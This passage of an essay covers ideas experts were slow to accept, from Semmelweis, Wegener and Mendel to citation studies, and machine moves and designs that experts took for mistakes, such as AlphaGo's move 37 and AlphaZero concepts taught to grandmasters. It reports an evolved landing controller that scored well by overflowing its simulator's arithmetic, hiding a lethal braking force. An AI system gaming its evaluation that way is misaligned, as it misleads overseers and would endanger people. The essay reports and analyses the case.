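The definition also fails to separate ideas that experts cannot connect to accepted knowledge from ideas that they think contradict it. Between 1914 and 1916 the chemist Michael Polanyi published a theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, supported by strong experiments. The theory required gas molecules on the surface to act independently of one another. Physicists had just discovered how much of the structure of matter depends on electrical forces, and this seemed to rule out such independence. Leading authorities found the theory ridiculous until a quantum account of molecular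 forces made Polanyi's results conceivable in the 1930s. They had rejected the theory because they could connect it to accepted knowledge and found a contradiction. The same is largely true of Avery's case, which belongs under artifacts that contradict what the judge believes. The full value of Avery's finding also depended on later work, since nobody yet knew how DNA could carry information.

A more serious problem with Stent's criterion is that false ideas can be premature too, so it predicts which ideas experts will ignore but not which ones they are wrong to ignore. In the years before Stent wrote, psychologists had reported that an untrained animal could acquire a trained animal's memories through an injection of tissue extract. Stent called the claim premature "whether true or false" and noted that few neurophysiologists had bothered to check it. Other researchers had trouble repeating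 the experiments, and the claim has since lost support.

Stent considered it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims, according to *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a UC Press book that revisits his thesis. Polanyi took the same view of his own rejection. He argued that science needs a dominant picture of the world at any time and a strong presumption against evidence that contradicts it, or researchers would spend their lives chasing errors. That is a good reason not to build on an idea yet, but it doesn't justify throwing the idea away.

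### Childbed fever in Vienna

People often cite Ignaz Semmelweis as an example of someone whose correct idea experts failed to recognize. In the 1840s he was an assistant at Vienna's General Hospital, which had two adjacent maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. Far more mothers died in the doctors' clinic, mostly of childbed fever.

| Period | Deaths in the doctors' clinic | Deaths in the midwives' clinic |
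|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 9.9% (1,989 of 20,042) | 3.9% (691 of 17,791) |
| 1846 alone | 11.4% (459 of 4,010) | 2.8% (105 of 3,754) |
| 1848, after handwashing began | 1.3% (45 of 3,556) | 1.3% (43 of 3,219) |

In March 1847 one of Semmelweis's colleagues died after a student's knife pricked him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the bodies of the mothers who had died. Semmelweis inferred that doctors, who did autopsies while the midwives did not, were carrying particles from corpses to women in labor. In May he had everyone in the doctors' clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The clinic's death rate fell from 18.3 percent in April to 2.2 percent in June.

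Historians give a more complicated account than the popular story that proud doctors refused to look at Semmelweis's proof. Some of the most distinguished physicians in Vienna supported him and announced his results for him, while he published no full account of his own until 1861. His critics also had arguments. Carl Levy, who ran the maternity hospital in Copenhagen, pointed out in 1848 that death rates in such clinics rose and fell for unknown reasons, so a few good months might be chance. This was a fair point, because the rate in the doctors' clinic had already dropped from 15.8 percent in 1842 to 6.9 percent in 1845 without chlorine. Levy suggested a cleaner experiment in which the dissections would stop for a while. He also doubted that the traces left under a fingernail could kill anyone, and before germ theory nobody could explain how they might.

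Semmelweis made his theory harder to accept by claiming that every case of childbed fever came from decaying organic matter. K. Codell Carter, the historian who translated his book, regards this claim of a single cause as the radical part, because physicians of the time assumed that the disease had many causes. Semmelweis later called his opponents murderers in open letters.

Any doctor could understand an instruction to wash their hands, but the idea met resistance because it contradicted what doctors believed about disease and about themselves. The hospital tested it by counting deaths, which did not settle the dispute because critics accepted that deaths had fallen and questioned the cause. Their doubts were reasonable in early 1848, but much less so after the death rate in the doctors' clinic had matched the rate in the midwives' clinic for a full year.

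### Drifting continents

The meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single mass and drifted apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and the same rock formations and the same fossils of land plants and freshwater reptiles turn up on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Wegener replied that continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and could not sink into it. He was right about that, but most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected drift until the 1960s.

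Wegener's case had real weaknesses. He suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that a tidal force strong enough to do this would have stopped the Earth from turning within a year. Wegener also relied on old longitude measurements that showed Greenland moving west by ten meters or more a year, when the true figure is a couple of centimeters. He supposed that continents plow through the ocean floor, but they move with it as parts of larger plates.

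The historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists rejected continental drift largely because they objected to how Wegener worked. He seemed to them to start with a conclusion and collect facts to support it, whereas they had learned to weigh several hypotheses at once. This conflict over method is one of Barber's causes. Oreskes disputes the explanation, often given in textbooks, that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, since they had accepted other phenomena, such as ice ages, long before anyone could explain them. Arthur Holmes had also suggested a workable mechanism by about 1930, slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust, but it persuaded few people.

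Geologists understood Wegener's proposal that continents drift well enough to list its faults, so it is another idea that contradicted what its judges believed. They changed their minds when surveys of the sea floor, made with instruments Wegener never had, found matching magnetic stripes on either side of the mid-ocean ridges. The stripes indicated that new crust was forming at the ridges and moving outward.

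### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brünn (now Brno), crossed varieties of pea and counted the offspring. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, the first generation had only round seeds. In the next generation he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of almost exactly three to one. He explained such ratios by supposing that parents pass on separate units that do not blend. He presented the work in 1865, but it had almost no effect until 1900, when three botanists reported similar results.

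Stent also considers Mendel's discovery premature. Biologists of the 1860s knew of nothing in the cell that could correspond to Mendel's units, and they were not used to statistics. By the end of the century they had seen chromosomes and watched them separate when cells divide. Stent's explanation is plausible, but the timing fits it poorly, because the botanists of 1900 reached the ratios by breeding plants, and biologists worked out the link with chromosomes over the next two or three years.

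Mendel's article went to more than a hundred libraries, he sent copies to leading botanists, and a standard survey of plant hybrids mentioned him in 1881, so the legend that the paper was lost is wrong. Readers took the article to be about hybrids, the subject named in its title, and historians still disagree about whether Mendel saw it as a general theory of heredity. He also published evidence against his result. The botanist Carl Nägeli encouraged him to work on hawkweeds, whose hybrids did not show the pea ratios. Hawkweeds mostly set seed without fertilization, but nobody knew that at the time, so a careful reader could conclude that peas were a special case.

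Mendel's three-to-one ratio was easy to understand. It was neglected because few people looked at it closely, and those who did had no use for it, since its value depended on later work.

### How common delayed recognition is

Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, reports that researchers whose papers go uncited sometimes claim, when they are evaluated, to be ahead of their time. He calls this the Mendel syndrome, and he wanted to measure how often such a claim is likely to be true. He defined a sleeping beauty as a paper that goes almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. He defined deep sleep as an average of at most one citation a year over five to ten years, and measured the awakening by the citations in the next four years.

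Of roughly a million papers published in 1988, 41 were rarely cited for ten years and then received 21 to 30 citations over the next four. Only seven received more. By van Raan's fitted equation, doubling the number of later citations makes a case about a hundred times rarer. His most extreme example is a 1986 paper on supergravity by Larry Romans, which nobody else cited for ten years and which then received 64 citations in four. Joseph Polchinski independently came upon the same phenomenon in 1995, and a colleague happened to remember Romans's paper.

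*The Myth of Delayed Recognition* (Glänzel and Garfield, 2004) reached a similar result from 450,000 papers published in 1980. Sixty of them, or about 1.3 in every 10,000, received few citations in their first five years and a great many in the next fifteen.

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that such counts depend on arbitrary thresholds. They replaced the thresholds with a "beauty coefficient", B. Draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year, t_m. Let ℓ(t) be the height of the line in year t and c(t) the actual citations. Then

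B = Σ (ℓ(t) − c(t)) / max(1, c(t)), summed from t = 0 to t = t_m.

Suppose a paper gets no citations in years zero through nine and ten citations in year ten. The line rises by one citation a year, so the gaps between the line and the paper's yearly citations are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, which add up to a B of 45. A paper whose citations follow the line has a B of zero.

Among more than 22 million papers, the researchers found a continuous range of scores, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. They conclude that the phenomenon is "not exceptional". This only partly conflicts with the earlier counts, because most papers still have low scores and van Raan had also described a continuous distribution. Extreme cases are rare and milder delays are more common, so the number of sleeping beauties depends on how extreme a delay must be to count as one.

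A high score for delayed recognition does not always mean that experts missed something. The top 15 papers include the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete. Its awakening is dated to 1994, but Niels Bohr published a reply within months of its appearance. Another is a 1958 recipe for graphitic oxide, which became popular in 2007, after physicists had learned to isolate graphene. Chemists in 1958 did not misjudge the recipe, because its main use did not exist yet. Citation counts also cannot identify ideas that experts rejected but kept discussing. Geologists argued over Wegener's work for decades, so it would hardly count as asleep.

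Researchers in other disciplines were usually the ones who eventually recognized the neglected papers. For about 80 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own discipline.

In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) first identified unusual papers and then tracked their citations. For each of 661,643 research articles from 2001, they checked whether the reference list paired journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together. A new pair counted for more if the two journals had little in common. About 89 percent of the articles contained no new pair. The researchers called an article highly novel if it scored in the top 1 percent of its field, and compared citations over 15 years, allowing for field, number of authors and length of reference list.

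Highly novel articles had 57 percent higher odds of ending up among the 1 percent most cited than articles with no new pair. In the first years after publication they were less likely to be in that group, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. They also appeared in less prestigious journals. Their advantage came entirely from citations in other fields, where their odds of being among the most cited were 95 percent higher. Within their own field, they had no significant advantage even after 15 years.

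Novelty was still risky. Highly novel articles had 15 percent higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth rather than the middle of the range. And if an ordinary article has a 1 percent chance of becoming a hit, 57 percent higher odds raise that to only about 1.6 percent. The measure may slightly overstate how well novel articles do, because the main analysis counted a new pair only if a later paper reused it within three years, which leaves out combinations that nobody took up.

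### From neglected people to neglected machines

Experts rejected the ideas of Semmelweis, Wegener and Mendel, and people remember these cases because the ideas turned out to be right. Few remember the far larger number of rejected ideas that turned out to be wrong, so the famous cases are weak evidence that experts will reject the best ideas of machines. Physicists who dismissed cold fusion in 1989 were also rejecting a claim that contradicted accepted theory, and nothing since has shown them to be mistaken. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about one chance in a thousand of becoming a sleeping beauty, a paper that attracts many citations after years of neglect. Van Raan told the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP that the great majority of unnoticed articles will stay unnoticed "simply because they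 are not interesting". He can't be sure that this is true of each one, since a good paper that nobody rediscovers looks just like a bad one. But most of what an arbiter would keep by accepting everything that experts overlook would be worthless.

These cases are good evidence that experts resist ideas that contradict their beliefs and are slow to see uses that do not exist yet. But we cannot infer from them how people would treat a discovery that no human could ever understand, or whether any such discovery exists, because every idea here came from a person who understood it, at least in part, and others came to understand it too.

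Slow recognition could still do a great deal of harm in an open-ended search. Geneticists took eight years to accept Avery's result. In that time, a system that makes 10,000 artifacts a day would produce about 29 million, none of them descended from the one its arbiter rejected. Science also has safeguards that a program may lack. Mendel's article stayed in libraries, and other botanists found the same ratios independently. If a program deletes whatever its arbiter rejects, the idea is lost unless the search happens to find it again.

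The history suggests some remedies. A program could archive rejected artifacts with the reason for each rejection, and reconsider them when that reason no longer holds. Under this rule, geneticists would have returned to Avery's paper as soon as Chargaff's measurements removed the main objection to it. The program could also show artifacts to judges from neighboring fields, since outsiders often find a use for a neglected paper. Both remedies would help with the mistakes in these cases, though neither makes an artifact easier to understand. A quick test with an undisputed result would help more. In Go, for example, commentators who thought move 37 was an error only had to wait for the end of the game.

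## Machine moves and designs that experts took for mistakes

AlphaGo played move 37 on March 10, 2016, in the second of its five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. The move has become the standard example of experts mistaking a machine's good idea for an error. Later retellings have added details, some of them doubtful.

### A stone on the fifth line

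Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. Players count lines inward from the edge, where territory is easiest to enclose. In a shoulder hit, a player places a stone diagonally from an enemy stone, on the side facing the center, to press it toward the edge. Players usually do this to a stone on the third line, because its owner then gets only a thin strip of territory. AlphaGo instead played on the fifth line, against a stone on the fourth. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that, to a trained eye, this seemed to give the opponent territory instead of limiting it.

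The main English-language commentators were Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank of nine dan, and Chris Garlock, an amateur. According to Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, one match commentator checked his screens to see whether there had been a mistake. Cade Metz's report for Wired, *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (2016), attributes the widely quoted remark "I thought it was a mistake" to Garlock and reports that Redmond only called the move very strange.

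Fan Hui, the European champion, was harsher. He had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo and then helped DeepMind look for the program's weaknesses. In the documentary *AlphaGo* (2017), which Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact* transcribes, he recalls his first reaction: "It's just bad. We don't know why." He was applying a rule that generations of players had found reliable, but he had no argument ready for why it should hold in this position. Other commentators in the film call the move original and exciting, and one admits that he can't yet tell whether it is good or bad.

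Accounts of Lee's reaction differ. The documentary is the best source because it follows the scene as it happened. It shows that Lee had already gone out to smoke when AlphaGo chose the move, and that he found the stone on the board when he came back. He then thought for more than 12 minutes, where he would normally have taken one or two. Metz's report can be read as saying that Lee saw the move, left the room, and then took nearly 15 minutes to answer, and many people tell it that way. The longer figure may include time he spent outside with his clock running. Gigaom reports that Lee later called the move "creative and beautiful". At the press conference that day, he said he was speechless and had never felt he was leading, according to American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016).

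### What "one in 10,000" measured

Google announced after the match that move 37 had a one in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. This was AlphaGo's own estimate, which a member of the team found by looking inside the program after the move. AlphaGo had a policy network, trained to imitate the games of strong human players, that suggested moves to consider, and a value network that estimated the chance of winning from any given position. A search used both networks to try out many continuations and chose the move with the best prospects.

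The figure therefore measures how unusual the move was by the standards of the mostly amateur games in the training data, not how good it was. With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were open, so a person choosing at random would have picked this one about 30 times as often as the estimate implied for a human player. People do sometimes play such moves on purpose. Google gives the same estimate, one in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in game four, the only game he won.

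### How good the move was

Experts changed their minds about the move within hours, compared with eight years for Avery's result about DNA. In the documentary, Fan describes warming to the move the longer he looked at it. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* records that after the game Redmond praised AlphaGo's "innovative and dangerous looking moves" and said the program had made them work. On the same day Anders Kierulf, who writes Go software, explained in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) that the shoulder hit made an earlier move work. AlphaGo had played a probing move at 15 that professionals would normally save for much later, and it ended up with ten points of territory there.

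Move 37 was a good move that professionals of the time would not have considered, but analysis with stronger programs suggests that AlphaGo could have done about as well without it. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), because about a hundred moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a free program that plays far better than the AlphaGo of 2016, would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's main developer adds that the program's estimate of who is ahead hardly changes when AlphaGo plays the move, that Lee's reply was fine, and that both players had other options that were about equally good. A recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of around 25 percent before any search.

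### Why the doubts cost nothing

The commentators' opinions of move 37 had no effect on the game or its result. AlphaGo chose the move, and Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer, placed the stone for it. Hassabis said that the commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning during the second half, while AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances kept rising. Lee resigned after 211 moves, more than ten points behind.

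Winning a game is weak evidence that any one move was good, however. AlphaGo played 106 stones in that game, and the win does not show which of them helped. People celebrated Lee's move 78, for example, as the stroke of genius that won game four, but Go Magic reports that modern analysis finds AlphaGo still comfortably ahead after it. The move succeeded because AlphaGo answered it badly. If KataGo's analysis had shown move 37 to be a blunder, AlphaGo's win would not have refuted that analysis.

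If DeepMind had required a professional to approve every move, Fan, judging by his first reaction, would have refused move 37, and AlphaGo would have played its second choice. That move was probably about as good, so AlphaGo would probably still have won. Repeated refusals would have done more harm. If the professional had refused AlphaGo's best move once in 20 turns, and each refusal had lowered its chance of winning by one percentage point (both numbers are invented), its chance would have fallen by about five points over a game in which it played 106 stones. A program well ahead of its opponent would still be likely to win after a loss of that size.

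The arbiter would also have prevented some real mistakes. After AlphaGo fell behind in game four, it made strange moves that lost points, and any professional would have stopped a few of them. But such mistakes are hard to tell apart from moves that only look bad. Late in game two, commentators took move 167 for a blatant mistake because it gave Lee a fighting chance. AlphaGo, however, was built to maximize its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would prefer a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half to an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. An arbiter who judged moves by the points they gained would reject moves made for this reason along with the blunders.

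The damage would be much greater if the arbiter also controlled the program's training. AlphaGo improved by playing many millions of games against versions of itself and reinforcing whatever led to wins. If someone had removed every fifth-line shoulder hit from those games, no such move could have contributed to a win and been reinforced, so the program would have stopped proposing them. The arbiter would then find fewer and fewer moves to refuse, and might well conclude that the approval rule did no harm.

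To screen AlphaGo's moves by human judgment, DeepMind would have needed a model as the judge, because no person could have reviewed millions of games. AlphaGo's policy network, which predicted what strong human players would do, was a plausible candidate. A rule excluding any move to which it gave a probability below one in 1,000 would have ruled out both move 37 and Lee's move 78. AlphaGo used the network only to guide its search, which could still select an improbable move if the estimated chance of winning was high enough.

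### Backgammon and chess

In backgammon, unlike in Go, luck matters so much that winning one game is almost no evidence that a particular play was good. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, and described it in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995). With several opening rolls that include a one, experts liked to "slot", moving a single checker onto a valuable point where the opponent might hit it, in the hope of making the point safe on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead used the one to separate the two checkers farthest from home, a quieter play that most experts had rated lower.

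Analysts could compare the two plays with a rollout, playing the same position to the end many times with fresh dice and averaging the results. Tournament players also tried the program's play and did well with it, and within a few years slotting with these rolls had nearly vanished from serious competition. Unlike in Seoul, the experts were the judges here, since each was free to ignore the program. They adopted its play because it was easy to test and the tests kept giving the same result.

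Chess endgame tables leave no room for dispute. A programmer starts from every possible checkmate with a few given pieces and works backward, recording for each position whether one side can force a win and how many moves it takes. Chess theorists had believed since 1851 that a lone knight could often hold off two bishops by reaching a particular defensive setup. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops win from almost every position, though winning can take 66 moves. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position in which the shortest forced win takes 243 moves.

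The Dutch writer and chess player Tim Krabbé said of Stiller's discoveries that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than someone who learned the game yesterday. For most of the 243 moves, a strong player watching without the endgame table would see no progress, only pieces wandering about. Yet every move is correct, with the same kind of certainty as a computer-checked proof.

In tournament play, the defender could draw most of these very long endgames, because the usual rule lets a player claim a draw once 50 moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move. The bishops' win corrected what chess players believed, whereas the 243-move win is closer to a marvel, and a judge would be right to rank it low for usefulness in play.

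### Robots, circuits and detectors

Games have fixed rules and an undisputed winner, but designers of machines usually have to write their own test, which can be flawed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2020) collects first-hand stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. Lehman and colleagues complain that researchers often treat such surprises as obstacles, when some deserve study in their own right.

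Researchers wanted a large collection of gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, so that the robot could keep walking if it was damaged. They assumed it couldn't walk without its feet ever touching the ground, but the program found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and walks on its elbows. Deleting that result as an obvious glitch would have meant losing a gait that could be useful to a robot with broken feet.

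In another story, a program evolved a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier, and the controller soon got nearly perfect scores. It applied a braking force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic, and the simulator recorded the force as zero. In a real landing, that force would have destroyed the plane and killed the pilot. The researchers' suspicion was justified here, but they could confirm it only by investigating how the controller got its scores. An outcome test run in a simulator still requires a person, or something else, to check that the simulator is right.

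Testing in the physical world removes this problem but can raise others. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip to tell a low tone from a high one, and scored each candidate by running it on the actual chip. The winning circuit used very few components. Some had no apparent connection to the output, and an engineer reading the diagram would have removed them as useless, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It evidently relied on physical side effects that designers normally try to exclude, so it worked less well on another part of the chip or at a very different temperature. Although the circuit did distinguish the tones, this sensitivity would have made it nearly useless to a manufacturer.

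The clearest recent case comes from physics. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space from events such as the merger of two black holes. Detectors such as LIGO in the United States pick them up by comparing laser beams in two long perpendicular arms. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes a program that could freely arrange lasers, mirrors and other parts in a simulation and adjust them for sensitivity. The best designs would let a detector observe certain events in up to 50 times the volume of space. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, a 50-fold increase means detecting them nearly four times as far away.

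Rana Adhikari, who has worked on LIGO for decades, told Quanta Magazine in *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.* (2025) that the AI's first designs were a mess, with no symmetry or beauty. He said he would have called one ridiculous if a student had brought it to him. After months of work, the physicists understood one odd feature, an extra ring several kilometers long in which light circulates before it reaches the sensor. The ring reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice.

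By Adhikari's account, an expert who could reject designs on sight would have thrown out a good one. The physicists kept studying it because of its simulated sensitivity, and they eventually understood it. The case is less conclusive than move 37, because nobody has built any of these detectors, and the carrier-landing story shows how far a simulation can mislead. People at a funding agency will also have to decide whether to approve building one long before they have any real measurements to go by.

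### When the answer key is wrong

In all these cases, something other than human opinion eventually scored the move or design. Many tests of AI systems instead compare the system's answer with an expert's written answer, so the expert's mistakes become part of the test.

Suppose physicists give an AI model 50 calculations from their unpublished research and mark its answers against their own solutions. Three of those solutions contain errors nobody has noticed. The model gets all 50 right, but the physicists mark three of its answers wrong.

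In this invented case, the physicists could find their errors by reworking the three calculations, so the model's answers are not beyond human understanding. They are marked wrong only because the marking treats the physicists' solutions as correct. The model scores 47, while a model that reproduced the physicists' errors would score 50. If engineers used these scores as a reward in training, they would train the better model to replace its correct answers with the physicists' wrong ones.

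A second expert can rework the calculations in which a strong model and the answer key differ, which takes fairly little work as long as disagreements are rare. It takes a lot of work when the model is usually wrong, because most disagreements are then the model's errors, and an expert who has checked 40 of them without finding a mistake in the key will be tempted to skip the next one.

### Errors taken for depth

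People can also make the opposite mistake and see brilliance in a machine's error. In May 1997 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won the first game of his rematch against IBM's computer Deep Blue. Near the end, in a lost position, Deep Blue made a rook move that served no visible purpose. Kasparov's team analyzed the alternatives that evening and found that these also lost, some only after a very long sequence of moves. They concluded that the computer must have looked 20 or more moves ahead and rejected a defense that a human would have tried.

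Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later gave Nate Silver a more mundane explanation for the rook move, which Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Campbell said a bug had kept the program from choosing a move, so it picked one at random, and the engineers fixed the bug before the second game. Kasparov resigned that game in a position that analysts later found he could probably have drawn. Silver suggests that the rook move had led Kasparov to overestimate the machine, but this is conjecture, since Deep Blue also played strong and surprising moves in the second game.

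Go commentators faced a similar temptation after move 37. In game five AlphaGo made an early move that looked wrong. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) says that it "could have been a creative and effective new move", but also quotes Redmond comparing it to the program's mistake in game four. The British Go Association calls it a clear mistake that lost perhaps five points. AlphaGo won anyway, so here too the win is little evidence that any one move was good. A year later the professional Zhou Ruiyang told Google DeepMind (2017) that thanks to AlphaGo "no move is impossible to play anymore". This attitude is liberating for a player looking for ideas, but a judge who adopted it would have no grounds for rejecting anything.

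A move's strangeness by itself is, if anything, a bad sign. Hassabis says in the Google Arts & Culture piece that anyone can play an original Go move by playing at random, and that a move is creative only if it also works. Human players would hardly ever have chosen most of the roughly 325 open points at move 37, and nearly all of those were bad. Fan's instinct to reject such moves was usually sound, but AlphaGo had beaten him five times and had beaten Lee the day before, which gave him a reason to make an exception.

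A good record is not enough either, since Deep Blue had one too. AlphaGo played move 37 because its search found better prospects of winning there than with the alternatives, while Deep Blue played its strange move after its search failed to settle on anything. This difference was not visible on the board, but the engineers could find it in the programs' internal records. An arbiter who cannot judge a strange proposal can at least check whether the machine rated it above the alternatives.

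## How much people have learned from superhuman game programs

Professionals came to accept move 37 within hours, but accepting a good move is easier than finding a similar one. If players can study a superhuman program and then find such moves in positions they have never seen, people can learn at least some discoveries beyond present human knowledge. Chess and Go offer the most direct evidence, because players have studied the programs for years and researchers can score every move.

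### Finding unfamiliar ideas inside AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Like AlphaGo, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Each of the network's many layers turns the position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that an idea corresponds to a weighting of the numbers in one layer, called a concept vector.

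To find a vector, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with one it had considered and rated lower. Let z⁺(t) be the layer's numbers after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻(t) the numbers after t moves of the inferior line, and v the vector. The problem to solve is:

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every t up to T.

The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results, so the preferred line has to score at least as high as the other at every step. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights. Keeping it small leaves most weights at zero, which removes whatever is irrelevant to the choice. All-zero weights would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version also needs a minimum margin. Suppose a layer had only three numbers: 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line, and 2, 3 and 4 on the other. A weight of one on the second number and zero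 on the rest gives the preferred line a score of 5 and the other a score of 3, so the second number may track the idea behind the plan. If a plan works by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, chose different moves. Many of the resulting vectors still represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so they used two filters.

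The first stage tested whether another program could learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers collected more positions that met the same condition and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than a fifth of them. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

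The second filter tested whether the concept was absent from human games. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the patterns that grandmasters' games produce in the network, and then from those that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the closer match, which eliminated another 27.1 percent of the remaining vectors. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters. A concept absent from human games could still be known to people, since a grandmaster may understand a plan that never comes up in play.

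### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each of three phases. In the first phase, the players looked for the best move without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated, but no explanation in words. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

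| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players' combined score rose from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the players had become better at predicting the program. This is close to what Hughes and colleagues mean by learnability. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

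The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the changes they list imply one of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

The cause of the gain is harder to determine. Schut and colleagues report no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, although they used such a comparison for the student programs. The players may have learned only that the answer tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but reply that players of this caliber look for such moves anyway. That is plausible, but a grandmaster who scored 0 out of 12 had presumably been looking for them too. The random division of puzzles may also have made the final set easier for some players.

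Other features of the study could have hidden learning or left out difficult ideas. The players had a fixed amount of time, and more might have helped. The method finds only ideas that a simple weighting can express, and it looks for one idea per plan, although a plan may combine several. Most importantly, the grandmasters never saw concepts that the student program failed to learn. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but it does not show what share of them people could learn.

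### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides far more data, but not from a controlled teaching experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the Go program KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after KataGo's own best move. The move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55 percent chance of winning and the player's gives 52 percent, the player's move scores 97.

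To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database. They considered a game more novel if this move came earlier.

The quality of players' moves had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. The quality of familiar moves rose by about 0.6 percentage points and that of novel moves by about 1.1, so novel moves, which had scored 0.6 points below familiar ones, now scored only 0.1 below. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.6 points per move would add up to roughly 18 points against an opponent who had not improved, if the gains simply accumulated.

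Much of the improvement could be memorization, so Shin and colleagues tested for it in several ways. When they removed the human moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40 percent of the total, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Move quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99 percent of games have diverged from every recorded sequence by move 21. Players also improved in their replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line. Finally, the researchers added 600,000 program moves to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's win, so that copying a program would no longer count as novel. This hardly changed the rise in novelty.

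These tests make it very unlikely that players were only reciting whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorization of shorter sequences. Go players learn standard corner sequences that they reuse across games, so a board can be new as a whole even when one corner is familiar. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may still be its second choice, or another program's first.

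*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The paper also cites research showing that the quality of play began to rise only after a free program came out in early 2017, leveled off in less than two years, and rose considerably more among younger players.

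### New moves, fewer styles

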